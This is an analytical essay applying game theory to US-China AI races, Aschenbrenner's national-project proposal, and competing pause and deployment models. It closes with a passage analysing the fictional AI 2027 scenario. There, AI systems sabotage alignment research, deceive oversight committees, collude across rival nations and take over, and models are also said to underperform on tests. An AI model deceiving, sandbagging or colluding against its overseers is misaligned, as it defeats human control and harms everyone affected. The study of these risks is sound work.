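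In the RAND model, Tegmark's claim means that *A* is no bigger than *B*. Winning then brings no extra benefit, so a state has no reason to race even if its rival does. Tegmark therefore expects countries to restrict uncontrollable AGI out of self-interest, as they restrict unsafe drugs, while they push ahead with "tool AI" that people can control. This is close to harmony, but it depends on control being very unlikely. If the winner had a good chance of keeping control, *A* would exceed *B* again and states would again be tempted to race.

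### How a lead is supposed to change the game

Aschenbrenner ranks the possible outcomes more fully than the Commission does. In his view, losing to China would put everything at risk. A close race would also be terrible, because both sides would rush through the intelligence explosion, and even a narrow American win would probably be a "pyrrhic victory". He objects to a treaty because it wouldn't last, not because a lasting one would be bad. *Situational Awareness* mentions both the incentive to break out of an agreement and the fear that others will. Fear alone would fit an assurance game, but the temptation to cheat on a complying partner makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

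Aschenbrenner argues that Cold War arms control was more stable than an AI treaty would be, because each side kept thousands of warheads and cheating could not easily overturn the balance. An AI treaty would be more like abolishing nuclear weapons, since a secret crash programme could give one state a decisive lead within months. A state would struggle to hide a new 100-gigawatt cluster, but it could run stolen weights in data centres it already had. The danger of a breakout therefore depends heavily on how much compute it would require.

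A large lead is supposed to let the United States choose how carefully to proceed, because it would win whatever China did and would no longer have to guess China's next move. Aschenbrenner suggests that safety might require a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion. A country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead after that delay, while one with a two-month lead would be four months behind.

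The RAND model can show what this requires, with two changes. One state starts ahead, and the danger *c* arises only if the winner raced, as Roussel and colleagues assume. Suppose China is racing. Let *y* be the United States' chance of winning if it races too, and *x* its chance if it holds back. Holding back costs the United States (*y* − *x*)(*A* − *B*), because it is less likely to win. It also reduces the expected loss from the shared danger by *xc*, because a careful winner is safe. The United States should therefore hold back if

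*xc* > (*y* − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The values below are invented.

| US position | *y* | *x* | *A* − *B* | *c* | Cost of holding back | Danger avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with China | 0.50 | 0.30 | 80 | 10 | 16 | 3 | Race |
| Modest lead | 0.70 | 0.55 | 80 | 10 | 12 | 5.5 | Race |
| Modest lead, greater danger | 0.70 | 0.55 | 80 | 30 | 12 | 16.5 | Hold back |
| Large lead | 0.95 | 0.90 | 80 | 10 | 4 | 9 | Hold back |
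| Large lead, more at stake | 0.95 | 0.90 | 200 | 10 | 10 | 9 | Race |

A large lead helps because holding back then barely changes who wins, and the careful side is very likely to win. But the last row is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. The more decisive superintelligence is, the more necessary the race seems, but *A* − *B* also becomes larger, and a government needs a larger lead before it dares to slow down.

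The change to *c* also matters. Under the RAND model's original assumption, a Chinese race endangers everyone even if China loses. Holding back would then lower the United States' chance of winning and make no one safer, so no lead would justify it.

Washington would also have to know how far ahead it was. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains that this is difficult because developers can make their models underperform on tests, models may do so themselves, and no one knows how to establish the upper limit of what a model can do. A government that overestimated China would keep racing when it could safely stop.

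### Whether a project would provoke China

The size of the lead depends on China's speed as well as America's. Tegmark thinks a Western race virtually guarantees a Chinese one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* expects other countries to see a new Manhattan Project as a weapons programme, and warns that China could respond by racing or by threatening sabotage. The paper says one advantage of the present light-touch approach is that it doesn't alarm China in the same way.

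Proponents reply that China will race anyway. Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to notice the rising revenues and capabilities of American AI whether or not Washington starts a project. Kuiken told Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and shouldn't wait for a warning from its intelligence agencies. That is a reasonable precaution, but a government that always assumes China is further along than the evidence shows would find it hard to recognise Chinese restraint.

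Even if China is already racing, a US project could make it race faster. Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 36. If a project cut the US time by a third and China responded by doing the same, they would reach AGI in 16 and 24 months, and the US lead would shrink from 12 months to 8. The technical gap might be as wide as before, since each month would bring more progress, but the United States would have less time for any safety work that can't be rushed.

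Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that China would probably respond to a US national project by speeding up and trying harder to steal model weights. It says this could be wrong if China doesn't have enough compute to respond. The case for a project is therefore strongest if export controls work well, but Aschenbrenner himself thinks China could get around its shortage of advanced chips.

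### One project or several

Pooling the West's compute would speed up AI development, but Forethought lists several things that could slow it down, including more bureaucracy, less innovation and Chinese retaliation such as a blockade of Taiwan. *Situational Awareness* calls for security measures such as extreme vetting, constant monitoring and work in secure facilities, and *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that protection against states would slow both safety and capabilities research a lot. That slowdown may be worth accepting if the alternative is to let China steal everything, but it would leave the project with less of a lead to use for safety.

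The government could also protect several projects without merging them. According to Forethought, a single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but would attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than separate companies would. Forethought is unsure which effect is bigger.

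A merger's clearest advantage is that Western companies would stop racing each other, though regulation could achieve some of this too. A merger would also lose some benefits of competition, because rival developers scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralising AGI development would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. With no rival developers, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to discover that someone had trained a model to be secretly loyal to a small group. Congress could write checks and balances into the project, but an enormously powerful project might ignore them.

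Aschenbrenner thinks private control would be more dangerous than government control. He argues that courts, laws and military norms have restrained the American government for centuries, whereas special governance structures at AI labs collapsed when first tested. He suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials. But he also relies on generals being able to refuse illegal orders, a check that would not restrain a president with a perfectly obedient robot army. Elsewhere in *Situational Awareness*, he warns that a dictator with such an army would have no coup or rebellion to fear.

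*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of misuse as high under light regulation but low under a national project, because dangerous models would be less likely to spread. The project raises the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime from medium to high. The paper rates the risk of losing control as high in both cases, even though the project's lead is supposed to give it time to solve that problem.

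Some options fall between a merger and the present arrangement. Forethought suggests limiting a central project to the initial training and safety testing of models, which private companies could then adapt and sell. It has also explored joint development by several governments in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), though it doesn't plan to continue most of that work.

### Whether the lead would go to safety

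Aschenbrenner thinks a national project would be safer mainly because it could decide on its own to slow down, whereas competing companies could only do so safely if they all agreed. The project could delay a training run or move much of its compute to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

A project with the power to pause might not use it. Forethought points out that if the government created the project to beat China, stopping at the crucial moment could become politically harder, even with a bigger lead. The Commission describes a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which supports this worry because an official who proposed a six-month delay would be arguing against the project's stated purpose.

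Two years may also be too short. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that key safety problems could take years or decades to solve, and that a project moving at full speed may not notice them. MIRI's *Summary* of that paper adds that even a clear American victory wouldn't last, because the AI systems would end up with the power.

Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident that a government would handle these decisions well, and says only that leaving them to startups is closer to "praying for the best". This is an argument against private control. He rejects a halt for a separate reason, which is that no treaty would hold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* acknowledges that a national project could make a halt easier, because there would be fewer developers to stop. For that to happen, the project would need to decide in advance which warning signs should stop its work and who has the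 authority to act on them.

### From private labs to a state project

*Situational Awareness* predicts that the government will step in after a shock, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure or the discovery of Chinese spies in the leading labs. Aschenbrenner compares this with early 2020, when Congress went from ignoring Covid to spending more than 10% of GDP within weeks. The comparison makes a sudden intervention believable, but it doesn't show that it would come in time. He also uses the Manhattan Project to warn about delay, since Einstein wrote to the president in 1939 but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. With a similar delay, China could steal the labs' secrets before the government began to protect them.

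Greater government involvement is therefore quite likely, but merging the leading labs would go further. The Manhattan Project didn't have to absorb rival companies with their own customers and shareholders. Forethought notes that contracts and partnerships could meet many of the government's security needs, that antitrust law discourages monopolies, and that the market could support at least two projects if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train. A merger would probably need a crisis severe enough to outweigh these considerations. Aschenbrenner expects the project to begin between late 2026 and 2028, a period that has only just started.

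Aschenbrenner calls the prediction descriptive, but predictions can influence governments. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that presenting AI as a national security contest makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. The Commission made its recommendation five months after his essays appeared, but the timing alone doesn't show that the essays caused it.

### From a lead to a settlement

Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. The United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

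With the large lead in the table, and with *A* = 100 and *B* = 20, China can expect 27 if it refuses a deal and keeps racing while the United States holds back. If the deal is worth 40 to China when the United States keeps its promise and 20 when it doesn't, China should accept only if it thinks the United States is more than 35% likely to keep its promise. With the modest lead and *c* = 10, refusing is worth 51.5, so China would turn down the same deal even if it trusted the United States completely.

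Trust would be hard to establish. Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States would soon be able to destroy a rival's military without significant casualties, and a state that strong could break its promise with little risk to itself. Instead of taking the deal, China could attack American data centres while it was still able to. Aschenbrenner expects the incentives for such first strikes to be "tremendous", and offers the deal partly to prevent them. But China would have the most reason to strike just when it realised it was going to lose.

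The entente's offer would be less attractive because it ties the benefits of AI to support for promoting democracy. The Chinese Communist Party could see that as a demand to help bring about its own fall, like the Soviet collapse in 1991.

Aschenbrenner cites nuclear weapons as evidence that American leadership followed by a nonproliferation deal is the only path shown to work. But in 1946, when the United States was the only nuclear power, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. When it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, it had thousands of warheads, which the treaty let it keep.

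## The argument that racing to superintelligence defeats its own purpose

The case for a national project depends on the claim that superintelligence would let one state dominate all the others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept this claim for the sake of argument, but conclude that if superintelligence is powerful enough to justify a race, it also makes racing too dangerous.

### What Katzke and Futerman grant

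"The Manhattan Trap" grants that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. To provide that advantage, superintelligence would have to bring a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence.

They also grant that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival. International relations scholars call this view defensive realism.

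Katzke and Futerman don't defend either premise. Someone who doubts the decisive advantage, as Fearon does, can ignore their argument but has much less reason to race. The harder case is a government that believes in the military advantage and dismisses the danger.

### War, loss of control and dictatorship

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no need to race. The United States might keep its project secret, which is unlikely given the project's size. Or China might expect to win, but only a close race would give it that hope, and a close race leaves no lead to use for safety work. Better security doesn't solve the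 problem either, because stopping China from keeping pace by stealing research gives it more reason to attack.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less sure that war would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless activity. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely once an intelligence explosion was evident. If they are right, the danger could stay small for years and then rise quickly, so it would do little to deter a state from starting to race.

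Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage makes a loss of control both worse and more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is. A system that could overwhelm any military would threaten its own makers if it escaped, and a sudden jump in capability would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. The point about severity is hard to dispute, but the one about likelihood shows only that the risk is higher than it would otherwise be. It could still be 2%, well below the 20% at which the prisoner's dilemma became an assurance game in the Norland example.

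The remaining danger is that the few people who controlled superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals, which would make a coup far easier. A race also means building quickly and in secret, with little time to design safeguards. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants the United States to race in order to protect liberal democracy. It gives China's leaders less reason to hold back, although they might also fear whoever controlled such a system.

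### From the dangers to a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the race is a trust dilemma, or assurance game. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. (Their table puts the column player's payoff first; read in the usual order, it would describe a harmony game.) With these payoffs, a state should restrain if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, so even poor verification would be enough.

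That low figure depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone as well as the wide gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing that Katzke and Futerman stress. With the same gap, the state would need 50% confidence if racing alone were worth 9, and 91% if it were worth 9.9. Their argument therefore requires racing alone to be much worse than mutual restraint. The risk of a preventive attack would make it worse, but a state racing alone might be less likely to lose control because it has no competitor to hurry it.

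They also describe a case in which a rational state builds superintelligence anyway. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it lowered the chance of China building to below 10%.

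Treating conquest and extinction as equally bad is doubtful. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which makes the same simplification in its model, concedes that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. In Katzke and Futerman's example, treating conquest as less bad favours restraint. If conquest is 40% as bad as extinction and China would keep control of its system, the 20% chance of conquest is only as bad as an 8% chance of extinction. But the same assumption can also make cheating more tempting when catastrophe is unlikely, because a state that races and loses has less to fear.

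### Telling a superintelligence project from civilian AI

Katzke and Futerman take their account of verification from arms control research. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that arms treaties are rare because inspections that prove compliance can also expose military secrets. The problem is smaller when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, and Katzke and Futerman expect attempts to control all of it to fail.

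They think a superintelligence project would pass the test because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and would not be part of the economy until it succeeded. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further evidence. States could also keep their military AI out of the largest training centres, so that inspectors would learn few secrets there.

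But the largest data centres also serve civilians. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, which restates the argument for policymakers, compares the Manhattan Project's cost of about $30 billion in today's money with the $100 billion to $500 billion that investors have promised to Stargate, a commercial data centre venture. Satellite images can show Stargate's buildings, but not whether the chips inside are training a superintelligence or an ordinary product such as an office assistant.

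Unlike the Manhattan Project, AI companies sell the models they build along the way, and some of these speed up AI research itself. Rendall and colleagues point out that coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. An agreement not to race would therefore have to limit something inspectors can measure, such as the size of training runs, and would probably restrict some civilian AI.

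Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or train with much less compute. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. The case for verification is therefore strongest while superintelligence needs enormous data centres. If projects became easy to hide, secrecy could protect them from attack, which would also weaken part of the argument about war.

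### Whether leaders want what their citizens want

A leader's interests may differ from the state's interest in survival. If a president also values personally controlling superintelligence at 9, then under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, racing alone is worth 11 to the president, and mutual racing is worth 5.5 if each side has an even chance of winning. The president is then in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the citizens are still in an assurance game.

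Leaders might have other private reasons to hurry. A commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* suggested that, for an individual decision-maker, rapid progress could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. The post's author replied that few government officials think this way. Commercial interests are a more familiar problem. Rendall and colleagues say much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, and compare this lobbying with past cases in which groups that stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats.

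### A moratorium in each state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose whether to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe lowers both states' payoffs by *C*. As before, only a winner that raced can cause a catastrophe, and it does so with a probability of 15%.

Racing also makes a state more likely to win, but the advantage shrinks as uncertainty about the technology (σ) rises. When σ is 0.1, a state that races has an 82% chance of beating an equally capable rival that pauses.

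A mutual pause is stable if, for each state,

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − *e*^(−0.15/σ))(1 − *P*) − 1

where *P* is that state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The table applies their formulas to two equal states.

| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty σ | A mutual pause is stable above | Pausing is best even against a racer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* = 1.59 | *C* = 8.86 |
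| 1 | 0.2 | *C* = 0.76 | *C* = 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* = 0.81 | *C* = 5.91 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the lower threshold, an assurance game between the two thresholds, and a harmony game above the higher one. Since *C* could represent human extinction, 1.59 is a modest requirement.

But even if both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, with zero risk of catastrophe. The result depends heavily on the assumption of zero risk. If a pause cut the risk only from 15% to 10%, for the same loss of speed, the threshold for a stable mutual pause in the first row would rise from 1.59 to about 6. A government that doubts a pause would solve the control problem therefore has much less reason to join one.

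Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on the same model from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, adds that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to benefit from racing. That evidence is weak, because two states in an assurance game would also invest heavily if they didn't trust each other.

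### The suicide region

In Tan's model, two states choose when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gets

(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

and the other gets

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

*V* is the value of AGI, *S* is the second mover's share of it, π is the chance that the system is safe, *D* is each state's loss in a catastrophe and *I* is the cost of deployment. A state's expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether it goes first or second, so going first is better than going second if *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π]. But deployment has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π]. The suicide region is the range between these two values, where going first is better than going second even though deployment has a negative expected value.

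Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state can hope to avoid catastrophe by not attacking, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike is.

In a version of the argument written for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, states race because they see guaranteed defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. The formulas don't require that assumption, since defeat by a safe rival has a value of zero in them when the winner takes everything. In Tan's example, where the region begins at an AGI value of 12.5, treating defeat as a loss of 10 would lower that boundary to 2.5, so states would rush to deploy for an even smaller prize.

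### Why the two models disagree

The models differ on whether holding back makes a state safer. In Tan's model, a state that waits gains no safety because its rival deploys an equally dangerous system. In Roussel and colleagues' model, holding back does make a state safer, because a careful winner causes no catastrophe. If careful and hasty winners were equally dangerous, *C* would cancel out there too, and both states would always race.

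Tan's payoffs lead to a different result if neither state has to deploy. The table uses the earlier example (a cost of 10, an 80% chance of safety and a loss of 100 from a catastrophe). It also adds two assumptions to Tan's model: mutual waiting is worth zero, and if both states rush, each has an even chance of going first and only the first bears the cost of deployment.

| Value of AGI | Deploy alone | Both wait | Both rush | Wait alone | Game |
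|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −22 | 0 | −21 | −20 | Harmony |
| 30 | −6 | 0 | −13 | −20 | Assurance game |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | −5 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70 | 26 | 0 | 3 | −20 | Deadlock |

The suicide region, from 12.5 to 37.5, is exactly the range in which the game is an assurance game. States there rush to deploy at an expected loss only because each expects the other to rush. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, since they leave the payoffs unchanged, but in this region a pause that both sides trusted would be stable. Tan accepts something close to this, arguing that a state would stop rushing if it had reliable proof that its rival couldn't deploy for a long time.

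Such proof could become dangerous later, because if monitoring showed that one state was about to succeed, the other might deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a promise to share the benefits. In the example, the second mover would need a 40% share to remove the incentive to deploy before deployment was in the states' joint interest.

The models also disagree about what a limited AI disaster would do. Tan expects it to change little, because *D* doesn't affect the choice between going first and second. But in the row where AGI is worth 50, doubling *D* to 200 would make deploying alone worth −10 and turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A frightening accident could therefore make an agreement possible, even if it would not persuade either state to stop on its own.

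### When two states see different games

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same *C* and leave differing beliefs for future work. Their formulas can still show what would happen. Suppose two equal states are in a winner-takes-all contest with σ at 0.1, and a safe win is worth 100 to each. Beijing thinks a loss of control would cost 400, and Washington thinks it would cost 100. (These values are invented.)

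| | Value to Beijing | Value to Washington |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 20.4 | 57.2 |
| Both pause | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Both race | −17.5 | 27.5 |
| It pauses alone | −30.8 | 6.0 |
| Game it sees | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |

Washington does better by racing, whatever Beijing does. If Beijing knows this, it races too, although both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. If Beijing wrongly assumes that Washington shares its fears, it pauses alone and gets its worst outcome.

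Beijing could try to change Washington's mind about the danger. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail, and it could bring the two governments' estimates closer together. Washington would see an assurance game once it put the harm above 159. But if it put the harm at 200, it would still pause only if it was at least 79% sure that Beijing would too. Beijing, which puts the harm at 400, needs to be only 31% sure that Washington would pause.

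Beijing could also offer Washington a concession on condition that both pause. Washington gains only 7.2 by racing against a rival that pauses, so a concession worth more than that would remove the temptation to race while Beijing pauses. Washington would still need to be 89% sure that Beijing would pause if the concession were worth 10 to Washington, but only 49% sure if it were worth 30. Beijing gains 67.5 when a mutual pause replaces a mutual race, so it could give up a good deal and still be better off.

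Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty to need little enforcement because neither side would want to cheat. In this case Washington would want to cheat, so the treaty would need penalties or concessions even though Beijing sees only an assurance game. Agreement is harder still if a pause means nobody builds superintelligence. As *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* notes, a state that expects to win and thinks catastrophe unlikely can then prefer a race to a mutual pause (deadlock), while its rival does not. A concession would have to compensate that state for everything it expected to gain from the race.

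## AI 2027 and its race and slowdown endings

*AI 2027* has two endings, which depend on whether ten people vote to keep using an AI system that may be working against them. In one ending, a frightened Chinese government offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and the American president refuses because the United States is winning.

### How the authors wrote it

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was drafted one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and started again. Dozens of experts in AI governance and technical research commented on it. The race ending was written first because it seemed the most plausible. The slowdown ending was written afterward from the same branching point. *AI 2027* presents it as a best guess at how humans might still keep control, and says it relies on optimistic technical assumptions.

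The authors have since moved their forecasts later and then earlier again. In the race ending, AI can do all the work of the best AI researchers by August 2027, and superintelligence arrives that December. In July 2025 the authors pushed back their median date for a superhuman coder, an earlier milestone, by a year and a half. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which the authors later raised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

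The latest and largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of how fast Anthropic is making progress. They calculate that AI now speeds up that progress by a factor of about 1.7, which puts it five months ahead of the scenario.

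### From a stolen model to a two-month gap

In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. Its leading company, DeepCent, is six months behind OpenBrain, the fictional American leader. The Chinese government starts to nationalise AI research so that companies pool their algorithms and chips. It sends more than 80% of new chips to one secure site at a nuclear power plant.

China also plans to steal a model. OpenBrain would tighten its security after a theft, so Chinese leaders may get only one chance and have to decide whether to steal now or wait for a better model. In February 2027 they take Agent-2, which can triple the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of the model from each of 25 servers, and finish in less than two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little immediate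 damage because the Chinese site has cut its outside connections.

By August DeepCent is only two months behind, but it is moving at half OpenBrain's pace. China has 10% of the world's compute, OpenBrain has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. China's proposals for arms control produce no agreement. Officials in Washington would rather extend the American lead, and they draw up plans to give OpenBrain its American competitors' data centres and, as a last resort, to bomb Chinese data centres.

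### The vote

In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 has developed goals of its own and secretly intends to make its successor serve them. Researchers notice a warning sign when they add random noise to Agent-4 and it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been sabotaging its work on them. Probes of its internal activity also suggest it is thinking about deception and takeover, but the probes are known to give false alarms.

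After a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee. The worried researchers want OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is just two months behind. A slowdown would give up the lead unless the United States could sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a last-minute treaty, and both options seem extreme. The chief executive suggests extra safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

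| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| What leaders believe about the danger | Quick fixes have dealt with it | Agent-4 has been deceiving them |
| China's lag | Two months, then three | Two months, then none, then a small gap again |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| China's wish for a mutual slowdown | The president refuses | Talks produce nothing |
| Treaty | 2029, between two disloyal AI systems | July 2028, between a loyal American system and a disloyal Chinese one |
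| Result | AI kills humanity in 2030 | The committee controls superintelligence, and China's government falls around 2030 |

In the *AI 2027* race ending, Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which learns what evidence would make the committee trust it and supplies it. DeepCent falls three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States will use AI to overthrow the Communist Party and that the AI systems are out of control. He offers "unprecedented concessions" for a pause, and most Americans support talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" The race continues, and each country's AI persuades its military that the other side is building terrifying weapons.

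In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the hidden link between copies of Agent-4 and brings in enough outside researchers to increase its alignment expertise fivefold. The researchers question isolated copies about the same research. Because the copies can't coordinate their answers, they contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, writes out its reasoning in English so that people can check it. But Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent has caught up by December.

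More compute restores the American lead. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028, AI speeds up research 200-fold in the United States and 150-fold in China. The president's AI adviser lists a compromise with China as an option, but the president chooses "We win, they lose".

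The slowdown is an American pause of about three months in the middle of a race. China never slows down, and superintelligence arrives only four months later than in the race ending. When some of OpenBrain's researchers beg for more time to check the superintelligent model, the company refuses because DeepCent is too close.

### The game at the branch

When the committee votes, the lead, the compute and the evidence are the same in both endings, and so is what would count as a good or bad outcome. The members differ in how seriously they take the danger, and the ending changes if just two of them change their minds.

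The size of the lead still affects how much evidence the committee should need before slowing down. Holding back is better for a state with a lead if *xc* > (*y* − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the condition used earlier. With the invented values for a modest lead, the United States has a 70% chance of winning if it races and 55% if it holds back, and winning is worth 80 more than losing. If losing control would reduce the payoff by 200, the committee should slow down once it thinks a hasty winner has more than an 11% chance of losing control. If pooling American compute raised the two chances of winning to 90% and 85%, the threshold would fall to about 2%.

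Opponents of a slowdown argue as if the United States could slow down for only two months, even though the White House has had a plan to pool compute since August. They also assume that a Chinese victory would give China control of the future. In both endings, DeepCent's AI is also disloyal, so a Chinese victory would probably have meant another AI takeover.

In the race ending, the American position is deadlock, meaning that the president would rather both countries keep racing than both pause. China clearly prefers a mutual pause. The two governments could differ in this way even if they had the same values, because their chances of winning differ. In the Norland example, suppose Norland is far enough ahead to win 90% of mutual races. It then prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause unless it puts the risk of losing control above 17%. Estmark, which would win only 10% of the time, prefers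 a mutual pause at any level of risk.

A bargain is easier to reach when a country thinks the risk is high. If Norland puts the risk at 1%, a mutual race is worth 7.9 more to it than a pause. If Estmark puts the risk at 30%, it gains 15.1 from a pause, so it could in principle compensate Norland for pausing. If Estmark also put the risk at 1%, it would gain only 4.8, which is too little to compensate Norland. The American refusal in *AI 2027* therefore needs a further explanation, such as doubt that China would keep its promises or a belief that the winner could take whatever China was offering anyway.

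China's game is harder to identify. DeepCent rushes ahead while OpenBrain holds back, which fits a prisoner's dilemma. But a government in an assurance game would also rush ahead if it expected the American pause to be short, as it turns out to be.

Because the branch comes so late, both endings start from an established race. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also gives each of its scenarios two endings, but a race is only one of its starting points. Readers can therefore compare a world that has to get out of a race with one that never entered it, which they cannot do with *AI 2027*.

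### AI systems as players

A treaty game normally has two players, the governments. In *AI 2027*, AI systems with their own preferences negotiate for the governments, so the game has up to four players.

In the race ending, neither country's AI system is loyal to its government, and both systems aim to avoid fighting each other. They propose that the two countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which will supposedly care about everyone. Inspectors watch the countries replace their old chips and models. They can verify that the chips run Consensus-1, but they can't verify its goals, which are those of the two AIs that designed it. The treaty is a disaster for both governments even though neither cheats.

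Refusing the treaty might not have saved the two governments. By 2029 both have given AI systems a central role in their militaries, and AI 2027 puts the last realistic chance of keeping control of AI in December 2027. The treaty mainly removes the possibility that the two countries' AI systems will fight each other.

In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts the American system, Safer-4, and admits that it doesn't care about China. The two agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 will also help overthrow the Chinese government for an extra few percent. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a public peace treaty that appears to give both countries nearly everything they want. China's leaders think they are choosing mutual restraint, which has a payoff of 3 in the prisoner's dilemma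 table, but their actual payoff is 1.

The enforcement mechanism is ingenious and could also serve an honest treaty. Both countries gradually install chips that can run only the treaty's AI, which will defend the treaty against either of them. If the two sides are equally strong and the replacement is 30% complete, a country that breaks the treaty has 70% of its own strength and faces the other 30% plus all of its rival's. The odds are then 0.7 against 1.3, and they get worse as the replacement continues. Hidden data centres don't help much, because the country's own treaty-bound systems will search for them. Both governments have to trust the new AI rather than each other, which requires people to have solved alignment and to know that they have.

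A disloyal AI can also wreck a genuine negotiation. At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably disloyal and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. China suspects a trick, so the Americans offer tests that China can run itself. DeepCent-2 passes, and the Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests. Their warning is true, but a dishonest rival would have said the same thing, so China learns little from it.

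The July treaty is hard to believe. China has just refused to let the Americans examine DeepCent-2, but a month later it agrees to replace its chips with hardware that an American superintelligence helped to design. In December 2027 the two governments had failed to agree, even though engineers thought verification was feasible, because neither wanted to be seen to give in. Public opinion and fear of war have changed by July, but the scenario's explanation relies mostly on DeepCent-2 being extremely persuasive.

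### Whether the earlier steps are plausible

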